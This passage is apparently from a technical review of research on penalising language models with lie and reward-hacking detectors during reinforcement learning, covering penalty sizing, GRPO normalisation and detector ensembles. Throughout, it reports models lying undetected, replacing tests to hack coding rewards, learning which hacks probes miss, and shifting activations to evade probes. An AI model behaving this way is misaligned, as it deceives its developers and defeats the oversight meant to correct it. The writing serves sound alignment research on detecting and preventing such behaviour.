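The 14% comes from a single training run and 200 test prompts. Sampling error gives it a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 19%, which doesn't account for differences between runs. To compare runs, the researchers counted a lie as undetected if the probe scored it below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training, so the 14% isn't the share of answers that would get past the probe at the labelling threshold. In Cundy and Gleave's study, the 0.999 cut-off caught only about 80% of lies.

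Larger models were also more honest before any of this training. The smallest gave deceptive answers to around 80% of the prompts and the largest to fewer than 20%, partly because small models invent facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's deceptiveness and the reward model's preference for undetected lies both predicted how deceptive the final policy would be, with similar weight in most settings. So much of the improvement with scale comes from better starting models. To isolate the effect of the protocol, a developer would need runs at each size that use only the cheap reviewer.

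The newer study also suggests that the older one undercounted lies. Both used GPT-4o as the judge, but the newer study gave it a stricter prompt that covered omissions and misleading emphasis. For a policy trained at 70% recall, GPT-4o labelled 57.5% of answers deceptive with the old prompt and 74% with the new one. A human reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either label and agreed with the new prompt's label in 28 of them. Training had favoured partial disclosures and changes of subject, which GPT-4o often labelled truthful under the old prompt. Evaluating a policy trained this way requires a judge that recognises this kind of lie.

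### Removing the expert

Cundy and Gleave also proposed SOLiD-Defer, in which flagged answers get a score of −1 without any review. The developer still needs experts to label the probe's training data, but not the preference data. Given 60,000 truthful and 60,000 deceptive answers, a probe with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 48,600 answers, which experts would no longer need to review. Unlike screening, SOLiD-Defer keeps flagged answers in the data as examples of what to avoid.

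The two versions score flagged lies the same way and differ only when the probe flags a truthful answer. SOLiD gives that answer its usual score of 1, because the expert recognises it as true, while SOLiD-Defer gives it −1. Under SOLiD-Defer, if the lie in the same pair is also flagged, each answer is equally likely to be preferred. If the probe misses the lie, the lie is preferred 95% of the time. These false positives also train the reward model to penalise the features of honest answers that trigger the probe, which could teach the policy to avoid the probe as well as to avoid lying.

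Cundy and Gleave saw possible signs of this. SOLiD-Defer performed much like SOLiD up to 90% recall. Above that, deception rose again as false positives became common, though much of the rise came from one policy at 95% recall.

The 2026 study did not reproduce the rise. At 90% recall and above, both versions ended with about 10% to 20% undetected deception. Even with a probe that flagged about half of all truthful answers, SOLiD-Defer still matched SOLiD. The labelling rule partly explains this. If the probe has 99% recall and its errors on the two answers in a pair are independent, a 50% false-positive rate raises the share of pairs in which the label favours the lie from about 13% to 31%. The labels are much noisier but still favour the truth by more than two to one.

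In their summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues more cautiously say that SOLiD-Defer matches SOLiD only while false positives stay low. This is the safer assumption for a developer, because the encouraging result comes from a dataset where every pair contains one lie and one truthful answer. On real data, many pairs would contain two honest answers, and for those pairs the flags would train the policy to prefer whichever answer the probe scores as less likely to be a lie.

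### What false positives cost

When an expert reviews the flagged answers, false positives cost money instead of corrupting the labels. The cost depends heavily on which dataset the probe was trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on DolusChat, MASK (about 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie) and TrueFalseFacts (612 simple true and false statements), then used each probe to label DolusChat answers.

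The table applies three of their false-positive rates, all at 90% recall, to 100,000 honest answers. It adds 10,000 lies, of which the probe catches 9,000, and assumes each review costs $20.

| Probe's training data and model | False-positive rate | Honest answers sent to an expert | Cost of reviewing them | Share of all reviews that find a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, Llama | 0.3% | 300 | $6,000 | 97% |
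| TrueFalseFacts, Llama | 14% | 14,000 | $280,000 | 39% |
| MASK, Qwen (worst case) | 67% | 67,000 | $1,340,000 | 12% |

In the worst case, experts review 76,000 of the 110,000 answers, so the probe saves less than a third of the cost of reviewing them all. If each review cost $1,000, as it might for long coding transcripts, reviewing the false positives alone would cost $300,000 with the best probe and $67 million with the worst.

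This problem can also arise when the probe is trained on another model's answers. DolusChat's answers came from larger commercial models. When set for high recall, a probe trained on them flagged more than half of the truthful answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself. Training the probe on Llama's own answers reduced the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to spend on varied, representative training data for the probe before anything else.

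That data can also be expensive, because an expert has to find enough lies to train on. If lies make up a share f of all answers, Cundy and Gleave's formula for the total number of expert reviews is

reviews = (lies needed for training / f) + answers to label × (recall × f + false-positive rate × (1 − f))

If 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, a probe that needs 3,000 example lies takes 30,000 reviews to train. With 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it then flags 10,680 answers for review, bringing the total to 40,680 reviews. A cruder probe trained on 300 example lies, with the same recall but a 5% false positive rate, needs only 18,000 reviews in total. So when lies are rare, a less accurate probe can need fewer reviews overall.

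Using those 18,000 reviews on randomly chosen answers would catch only 15% of the lies, and lying would still get a higher average reward than telling the truth. The probe is most useful when lies are uncommon. If half the answers were lies, as in DolusChat, random checks with the same review budget as SOLiD could also remove the incentive to lie.

### Subtle lies and missing timelines

Each lie in DolusChat contradicts or conceals something in the conversation, which makes lies easy to define but also makes the setting contrived. A detector that reads the text can compare the answer with the background facts, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such detectors to outperform probes here. Probes should be more useful when the relevant information isn't in the text, but neither study tested that. Neither used reasoning models either, so there is no evidence on how SOLiD affects a chain of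 thought or how well a probe works on a long one.

The probe's high recall also depends on the kind of lie. When the researchers had the Llama models write their own deceptive answers, they usually had to instruct them to deceive. The probe separated these instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. Of the lies told without instruction, it flagged 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because many of these lies are subtle and some disclose the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. Some may be mislabelled. But SOLiD is meant to catch uninstructed lies, and it relies on high recall to avoid teaching models to evade the probe. A developer should therefore measure recall on uninstructed lies before trusting a figure like 99%.

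Both studies measured only the finished policies, after about 150,000 sampled answers in the first and 220,000 in the second, so neither recorded when deception began. The graphs that Hollinsworth and colleagues call training curves show how results vary with the probe's recall, not how they change during a run. The studies therefore can't show whether SOLiD delays deception in runs that end with a deceptive policy, or whether the honest policies would stay honest with more training.

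## Setting the size of the penalty

A developer who puts a detector's output directly into the reward has to decide how many points to subtract for each alarm. Hacking can still increase the total reward if the penalty is too small, but if it is too large, the policy learns more from the detector than from the task.

### When hacking stops paying

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a successful hack earns 3.5, minus the penalty λ if the detector catches it. An honest program earns 0.5 for compiling, plus 3 if it solves the problem, minus λ if the detector flags it by mistake. The average rewards are

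hack = 3.5 − λ × recall

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3 × solve rate − λ × false-positive rate

and honesty pays better when

λ > 3 × (1 − solve rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Wong and colleagues work through the first case in the table. The other rows change one or two inputs but keep the false-positive rate at 10%.

| Penalty λ | Recall | Solve rate | Hack earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
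| 3 | 90% | 35% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 35% | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 60% | 35% | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60% | 35% | −0.10 | 0.95 |

Hacking becomes the better choice if the penalty is halved or recall falls far enough. With λ = 3 and a 35% solve rate, hacking has the higher expected reward once recall drops below 75%. Doubling λ lowers that limit to 42.5%, which gives the developer some room if the detector gets worse during the run. However, the policy also gains λ by getting a hack past the detector, so doubling λ doubles the incentive to evade. If recall falls to the false-positive rate, no penalty works, because the detector penalises hacks and honest answers equally.

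The formula also helps choose a threshold, since the smallest workable penalty comes from the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate. At a 35% solve rate, the coding probe required a penalty above 16 at its strictest threshold, 4.7 at its standard one and 4.0 at its most lenient. The lenient threshold wrongly flagged 40% of honest answers, a large drawback for a slightly smaller penalty. Qwen3 235B, the standard judge, required about 3.1. The standard penalty of 3.0 was too small in all these cases.

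The true requirement is stricter for two reasons. The first is that GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so an average over problems can mislead. With the detector in the table's first row, an honest attempt at a problem the policy never solves earns only 0.2, while a hack still earns 0.8, so honesty is the better strategy there only if λ exceeds 3.75. A penalty that is large enough on average can therefore leave hacking better rewarded than honesty on the hardest problems, where the policy is most likely to learn to hack.

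The calculation also assumes that the policy can't tell which hacks the detector will miss. If it learns to write only those hacks, recall on its hacks is zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference. The calculation fit Wong and colleagues' results with simulated detectors, whose errors were random. With a real detector, a developer should treat the break-even penalty as a minimum.

### Why a cap on the penalty may not cap its influence

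A cautious developer might cap the penalty at 0.3, a tenth of the reward for solving a problem, and expect the detector to have about a tenth of the influence. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can defeat this. Suppose all n answers in a group earn the same task reward, and the detector flags one of them. The group mean falls by λ/n, so the flagged answer lies λ(n − 1)/n below it. The standard deviation is λ√(n − 1)/n. Dividing one by the other cancels λ:

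advantage of the flagged answer = −√(n − 1)

In a group of four, the flagged answer gets −√3, or about −1.73, whether the penalty is 0.003 or 3. In a group of 16, the size that Wong and colleagues used, it gets −3.87. Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which changes these numbers but still cancels λ. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the penalty loses its effect only when it is small compared with that constant. Groups of two are the extreme case because normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

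Groups with equal task rewards are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance that all G answers to a problem are right or all are wrong as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the solve rate. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, this is 44% with 16 answers. The paper also gives a figure of 44% across 215,608 maths problems of widely varying difficulty, with eight answers per problem. The task reward provides no training signal in these groups, so any penalty provides all of it. The policy then learns to avoid false alarms if all the answers are honest failures, or learns which hacks the detector misses if they are all successful hacks.

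The size of the penalty matters when the task rewards differ. For example, a group of four might contain one honest success, one caught hack and two honest failures that the detector doesn't flag.

| Penalty λ | Caught hack | Honest success | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | +0.89 | +1.10 | −1.00 |
| 1.5 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
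| 6 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 |
| 30 | −1.72 | +0.74 | +0.49 |

With λ at 0.3 or 1.5, the caught hack still scores better than an honest failure, so the update makes the hack more likely. A low cap on the penalty can therefore have very little effect in mixed groups, where a penalty could steer the policy towards honest solutions. It can still have its full effect in groups of hacks, where it can only teach the policy to evade the detector. Normalisation already limits the effect of large penalties, since no normalised score in a group of four can fall below −1.73. But a very large penalty gives an honest failure almost the same normalised score as a success, so the policy learns less about the task.

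A developer who wants a cap on the penalty to work can use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's spread. In the equal-reward group of four, the flagged answer then gets −0.75λ, so a smaller penalty has a smaller effect. Dropping the division also avoids the unstable updates that a very small spread can cause, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

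The change has drawbacks. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages shrink nearly threefold when rewards are 0 and 1 and only one of eight answers succeeds, so the developer may have to adjust the learning rate. In a small simulated run by Bay and Yearick, ordinary GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. This matters because slow progress on hard problems prolongs the incentive to hack.

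Another remedy, from *MO-GRPO* (2025), would make the problem worse. The paper addresses GRPO's tendency to optimise one of several rewards at the expense of the others by rescaling each reward by its variance, so that all of them contribute equally. This would scale up a small or rare detector penalty until it counted as much as the task reward.

Nobody appears to have directly tested a hard cap on a detector's penalty. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's weight but kept normalisation on.

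### Lighter and heavier penalties

Wong and colleagues set the penalty, λ, at 1.5, 3 and 6, which is 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct solution. They also varied the detection threshold and compared two kinds of penalty. A thresholded penalty subtracts λ only from flagged answers, while a graded penalty subtracts λ multiplied by the detector's score, so almost every answer loses some reward.

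To compare how much the detector dominated the reward in these designs, they averaged the size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Hacking had not yet emerged, so the measure mostly reflects penalties on honest answers. If a detector flags 10% of honest answers and λ = 3, the average penalty is 0.3. At a 20% solve rate the average task reward is 1.1, so the ratio is roughly 0.27. Doubling λ doubles the ratio.

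Designs in which the detector dominated more had less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. For probes, dominance also went with more representation drift, with a correlation of −0.24 (negative because activations that evade the probe produce negative drift). Squaring the correlations suggests that dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. The second figure may understate the harm from heavier penalties, because drift also appeared in runs where hacking took over. A heavy penalty that prevented hacking therefore removed one cause of drift while adding another. The judges' dominance ranged only from 0 to 0.15, which is too narrow a range to show much.

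Penalties did not reduce hacking when their weight or the detector's recall was low. As the break-even calculation predicts, hacking still earned more reward than honest attempts, even when the policy did nothing to evade the detector. With the standard probe and a penalty weight of λ = 1.5, a hack earned about 2.74 on average and an honest attempt 1.41. With λ = 6, a hack earned 0.44 and an honest attempt 0.97. At that weight, honest attempts earned more as long as recall stayed above about 42%, which left little margin because the probe's recall began at 51%.

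The heaviest graded penalty caused a different failure. In four of its ten runs (40%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 74%), the policy came to produce only incorrect answers, mostly short programs that didn't attempt the problem. Wong and colleagues count this collapse as gaming the detector. The runs that collapsed against a probe had a very large average drift of −0.62.

This can happen because of how the rewards compare. With a graded penalty of 6, a correct solution with a detector score of 0.5 earns 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. An honest failure with a score of 0.3 earns −1.3. A trivial program that compiles and scores 0.03 earns 0.32. In a group without a good solution, the trivial program earns by far the highest reward, so the optimiser makes such programs more common. Wong and colleagues found that nearly all the flagged answers in one such run were false positives.

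Collapse was rare, affecting 12 of the project's 670 training runs. Even with collapses counted as failures, the heavier penalty designs failed less often than the lighter ones. A developer can get most of this benefit at less risk with a thresholded penalty, which does not penalise honest answers that fall below the threshold. A reasonable starting point is a penalty somewhat above break-even for the hardest problems in the training set, with enough margin to allow for a drop in the detector's recall. If the solve rate drops while alarms become rarer, the developer should suspect a collapse.

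### Giving the policy more honest rewards

Raising the solve rate also lowers the break-even penalty. For a detector with 90% recall and 10% false positives, the break-even penalty falls from 3.0 at a 20% solve rate to about 1.9 at 49%.

Wong and colleagues tested this with three sets of 992 coding problems, which the policy initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a detector, all ten runs on the hardest set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easiest. That difference could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that hacking began about 70 steps later on the easiest set (p < 0.001). Among the runs that hacked, those on the easiest set ended up solving about four percentage points more of the test problems.

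Easier problems probably help by reducing the advantage that the first few hacks get. In a group of 16 answers, a single hack gets an advantage of +3.87 if all the others fail, but only +1 if seven of the others are honest successes. Without a detector, easier problems can't make honest attempts more rewarding than hacks, because a hack gets a reward of 3.5 and an honest attempt averages less unless the policy solves every problem.

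Giving partial credit for each test passed should work in a similar way, and it did lower the average advantage of the first 50 hacks. But hacking began only slightly later than without partial credit, a difference that could be due to chance, and was about as common by the end.

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides better evidence that it matters how much reward a model can earn honestly. Wu and Tang adapted the same coding loophole for two small open models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models tried to replace the tests from the start, but wrote tests that their own programs failed. After about ten steps they turned to honest solutions, and after about 25 they went back to hacking, this time successfully. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking.

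Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. This separates the effect of honest rewards from everything else that makes a problem easy. It also suggests that false positives could bring hacking back sooner, since a penalty that cancels the reward for many honest solutions also makes honest rewards scarcer.

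Easier problems are not always enough. In the medical task, always agreeing with the patient earns an average reward of 0.75 (1.0 or 0.5, equally often). The policy initially answered 25% of the hard questions and 56% of the easy ones correctly. Easier questions therefore narrow the reward gap between honesty and flattery without closing it, and the detector's penalty has to make up the difference. Many developers also can't avoid hard problems, because they want the model to learn to solve them.

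### Limiting the policy or the reward

A stronger KL penalty might let a developer use a weaker detector penalty. Wong and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't vary the KL weight in these runs. But in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a strong KL penalty kept many policies honest even when the detector's recall was mediocre.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also found a benefit from a larger KL penalty, in runs that optimised a reward model's score without a misbehaviour detector. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered that score but increased how often another language model preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's. Gao and colleagues, however, had found no such improvement in quality. A KL penalty also restrains honest learning. And because it measures changes in the policy's output, it does little to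 stop activations from shifting in ways that evade a probe while the text stays the same.

Fu and colleagues mainly studied a different limit, on the reward itself. Their method replaces the reward model's score r with

bounded reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer from the starting model. An answer as good as the reference earns 0.5, and no answer can earn more than 1. The reward rises quickly at first and then levels off, so the policy gains little from chasing extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

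The method worked very well with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. On a standard benchmark that corrects for answer length, a two-billion-parameter model trained on the raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons with its starting model, while the version trained on bounded rewards won 70.8%. A fixed ceiling on the score also reduced overoptimisation, but clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean did not, perhaps because the mean rises with the policy's scores and so raises the limit.

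The benefit was smaller with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with bounded rewards. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better, with 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues think that bounded rewards help mainly by keeping the critic stable, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO's normalisation may be another reason, because if two answers in a group of two have bounded rewards of 0.98 and 0.99, they still get advantages of −1 and +1.

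Bounding the reward helps a developer with a detector by limiting how much a hack can earn. If the reward has no upper limit, the policy may always find a hack that earns more than the penalty removes. If the reward is capped at 1 and honest answers earn 0.5, a hack can earn at most 0.5 more than they do before penalties. A detector with 90% recall and 10% false positives would then need a penalty of only 0.5 / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63. Fu and colleagues did not test a bounded reward together with a detector penalty, and like any break-even calculation, this one becomes unreliable if the policy learns which hacks go unflagged.

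### Discounting suspicious answers

Wu and Tang shrink the rewards for suspicious answers instead of subtracting a fixed amount. They call this advantage modification, although it changes the rewards before GRPO turns them into advantages. If they changed the advantages afterwards, the group's mean and spread would still be calculated from the original rewards.

Their detector is a single direction in the model's activations. They wrote pairs of sentences in which one version games a metric and the other does the task properly, and averaged the difference in activations. None of the sentences concerned coding. An answer's suspicion score is how far its activations point in that direction. They convert the score to z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average, and discount only answers with a positive z:

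subtracting: new reward = r − α × z

multiplying: new reward = r × (1 − α × S(z))

Here α sets the strength of the discount, and S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which runs from 0.5 to 1 for positive z. According to the paper, the activations come from the last token of the prompt. That would give every answer in a group the same score, so anyone copying the method should presumably use activations from the answer.

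| | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Subtracting, α = 2 | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Multiplying worked much better than subtracting, and recovered most of the coding ability that the policies lost when they learned to hack. Wu and Tang say this is because multiplying takes a lot from an answer that earned 3.5 and very little from one that earned 0.5, whereas subtracting takes the same from both. With α = 5, subtracting began to reduce accuracy.

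The strength of the discount mattered as much as its form. Neither version reduced hacking much with α at 1 or below. Raising α from 1 to 2 in the multiplying version cut hacking by Phi-4-mini from 84.0% to 24.9%, and raising it further made little difference. The formula helps explain this drop. Suppose half of a group are hacks and z = 1 for each of them. A successful hack earns 0.94 with α = 1, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, but −1.62 with α = 2. At that setting, the method goes beyond discounting and makes the reward of every above-average answer negative. In the subtracting version with α = 2, the same hack earns 1.5, which is still more than an honest failure earns.

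The method compares each answer's score with the group average instead of a fixed threshold, so it penalises many honest answers, even in groups with no hacks. This did surprisingly little harm when Wu and Tang trained policies without the loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the test problems with the multiplying version and 15.2% without any discount. But when every answer in a group is a hack, those with below-average scores keep their full reward, which may be why a larger α did not remove the remaining hacks.

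Wu and Tang discount only above-average answers so that the policy can't earn a bonus for unusually low suspicion scores. But a hack still gains whenever its suspicion score falls to the group average, so some incentive to evade remains. They did not report whether the policy had learned to lower the scores of the hacks that survived, or check those hacks with a second detector. They also did not compare their method with ordinary probe and judge penalties, so their results don't show whether discounting is better than a thresholded penalty of the right size.

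## Combining several detectors

No penalty is large enough to discourage hacks that the detector always misses. One remedy is to add detectors, so that a hack has to get past all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

Suppose three detectors each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and an alarm from any one of them counts. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a hack is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If their errors are identical, all three miss the same 20% of hacks, and two of them are redundant. Independent errors also produce more false alarms, because the three detectors together wrongly flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of honest answers, compared with 5% when their errors are identical.

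Real detectors fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the three share a single verdict on a fraction c of answers and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two detectors' errors is then c, and

share of hacks that all three miss = c × 20% + (1 − c) × 0.8%

| Correlation of errors | Hacks that all three miss | Honest answers flagged by at least one | Delay before missed hacks reach a given level |
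|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 14.3% | 70 steps |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 13.3% | 52 steps |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 9.6% | 33 steps |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 23 steps |

The last column reuses the example from screening, in which hacking doubles every 10 steps without a detector. It assumes that each detector always misses the same kinds of hack, so those hacks keep doubling from a lower starting level.

A correlation of 0.1 more than triples the share of missed hacks. In this model, even three fully independent detectors delay concealment by only 47 more steps than a single detector does. If the run continues, the hacks that all three miss still become dominant.

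### What each rule rewards

A developer can combine detectors' scores in several ways, and each gives the policy a different incentive. The table shows three detectors' suspicion scores, from 0 to 1, for four answers. From each row to the next, a hack gets past one more detector. Disagreement here is the standard deviation of an answer's three scores.

| Three suspicion scores | Average | Highest score | Average plus disagreement |
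|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the penalty is the detectors' average score, the policy gains each time it gets past another detector, so it can learn to evade them one by one. Taking the highest score prevents this, because the penalty stays the same until the hack fools all three. Flagging an answer when any detector fires has the same effect. (For reward models, which score quality instead of suspicion, the equivalent is to take the lowest score, which researchers call worst-case optimisation.) If the detectors' disagreement is added to the penalty, fooling only one of the three raises the total. Requiring all the detectors to fire before flagging an answer is the worst choice here, because the policy only has to fool the weakest.

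The stricter rules penalise honest answers more. The scores in the third row could equally come from an honest answer that one detector misjudges, and the highest-score rule penalises it as heavily as an obvious hack. In a group of 16 honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56% for a single detector with a 5% false-positive rate and 91% for three independent ones. When every answer in the group earns the same task reward, false alarms provide the whole training signal.

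On stored samples, averaging can look like the best rule. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and the developer resets the thresholds so that every option wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. One detector catches 80% of hacks, three independent detectors under the any-alarm rule catch about 95%, and their averaged score catches 99.6%. Averaging works so well because independent errors cancel out. If the scores have a correlation of ρ within the good samples and within the bad ones, n equally good detectors are worth

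n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three detectors are worth 1.5 and recall falls to 92%. Ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. But a test on stored samples leaves out the policy's response, and averaging is the rule that lets it evade the detectors one at a time.

The scores also need a common scale. If a probe's scores for honest answers centre on 0.6 and a judge's on 0.1, the probe will nearly always give the highest score. A developer can fix this by replacing each score with the share of known honest answers that score lower on the same detector.

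### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first tested these rules on reward models, where the policy's aim is to get a high score for a poor answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, copied Gao and colleagues' design, with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human preferences. They trained five small reward models on the gold model's labels, changing only the random seed, and compared three ways of combining them:

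average = mean of the five rewards

worst case = lowest of the five rewards

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance

To imitate disagreement between human raters, they also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped.

With best-of-n sampling, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, even when choosing among 12,500 answers. The plain average led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, because one model that badly overrates an answer can raise the average. With reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final score.

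Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged once a policy was optimised against one of them. Reward models built on the same pretrained model as that one still overrated the policy's answers, while those built on different pretrained models scored the answers much lower. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

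Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single model. But neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused stock formats. Every member of the ensemble gave these answers high scores, so no way of combining the scores could have helped.

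The two studies also disagree about the worst-case rule, which Coste and colleagues found effective and Eisenstein and colleagues found inferior to the alternatives. On the larger question, the second study is the better guide for a developer because Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human judgements in their dialogue and summary-quality tasks, while Coste and colleagues took their labels from another reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific hacks in the policies' answers.

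Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have tried putting several scoring heads on one shared network, training small add-on modules for each member, or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than the separate heads. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, members that share a pretrained network will probably share many of its errors.

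### Judges with scoring rubrics

Many developers now replace the trained reward model with an LLM judge and give it a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular question. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of these judges as the reward for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model.

Training on the average of two judges' scores worked less well than training on the better judge alone. On a benchmark of medical conversations, policies trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 separately scored 0.296 and 0.338, and a policy trained on their average scored 0.307. Leaving out the answers on which the two judges disagreed most, about 5% of the total, by giving them an advantage of zero raised the score to 0.347. A policy trained with a different pair of judges, using this filter and giving extra weight to whichever judge was more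 confident, scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On science questions, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

The medical result is less reliable than it looks. Dropping 5% of answers helped, but dropping 2% lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273 on a smaller test set, and disagreement doesn't obviously explain that pattern. Scores may vary a lot between training runs, and the published intervals for the medical scores reflect only the choice of test prompts.

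The experiment also measured the quality of answers, not concealment. This filter has a serious flaw when used with misbehaviour detectors. If one judge recognises a hack and the other doesn't, the filter discards the answer, so the policy receives no penalty for a hack that a judge caught. Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about safety problems that only one judge notices. Developers would do better to send answers to an expert when their detectors disagree, because at least one detector must be wrong.

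*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much judges' mistakes overlap. The researchers trained policies on a single judge and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Among the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met as training went on, they measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

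The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied what it required, or made a loosely related point. This suggests a shared weakness, though both judges come from OpenAI, and they may make the same kinds of mistake on different answers. To know how much combining them would help, a developer would need to count how often both accept the same bad answer.

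A flaw in the rubric can also affect every judge that uses it. Even policies trained with the strong judge became worse in ways the rubric didn't cover, such as factual accuracy and conciseness. When frontier judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred those from the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scoring. Adding more judges with the same rubric would not have fixed this.

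### Random and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made random errors, so there was no pattern to exploit. At 90% and 70% accuracy, these detectors suppressed hacking and preserved coding ability at least as well as the real probe and judge.

The 70% result is more informative, because the 90% detector was more accurate than the probe (76%) or the judge (86%). A detector that is right 70% of the time catches 70% of hacks and wrongly flags 30% of honest answers. Qwen3 235B, the standard judge, caught nearly as many hacks before training (67%) and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of honest answers. It should have done much better than the 70% detector, and it probably didn't because its errors were predictable. Still, the 70% detector only matched the real detectors, and most policies trained against those learned to hack. By the break-even formula, a hack earned 1.40 on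 average against the 70% detector, while an honest attempt earned only 0.65.

A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error even when the error is small. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. It learned sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced the two together. In the other two settings, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

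This is why running the same judge three times is a poor substitute for using three different judges. Repetition averages out the judge's random errors, which the policy can't exploit anyway, but leaves its systematic errors in place.

A test before training can't show how predictable a judge's errors will turn out to be. Wong and colleagues describe their four judges as performing similarly on stored coding answers, although the details vary:

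| Judge | AUROC | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.82 | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.84 | 85% | 67% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.88 | 87% | 84% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.91 | 92% | 87% | 4.7% |

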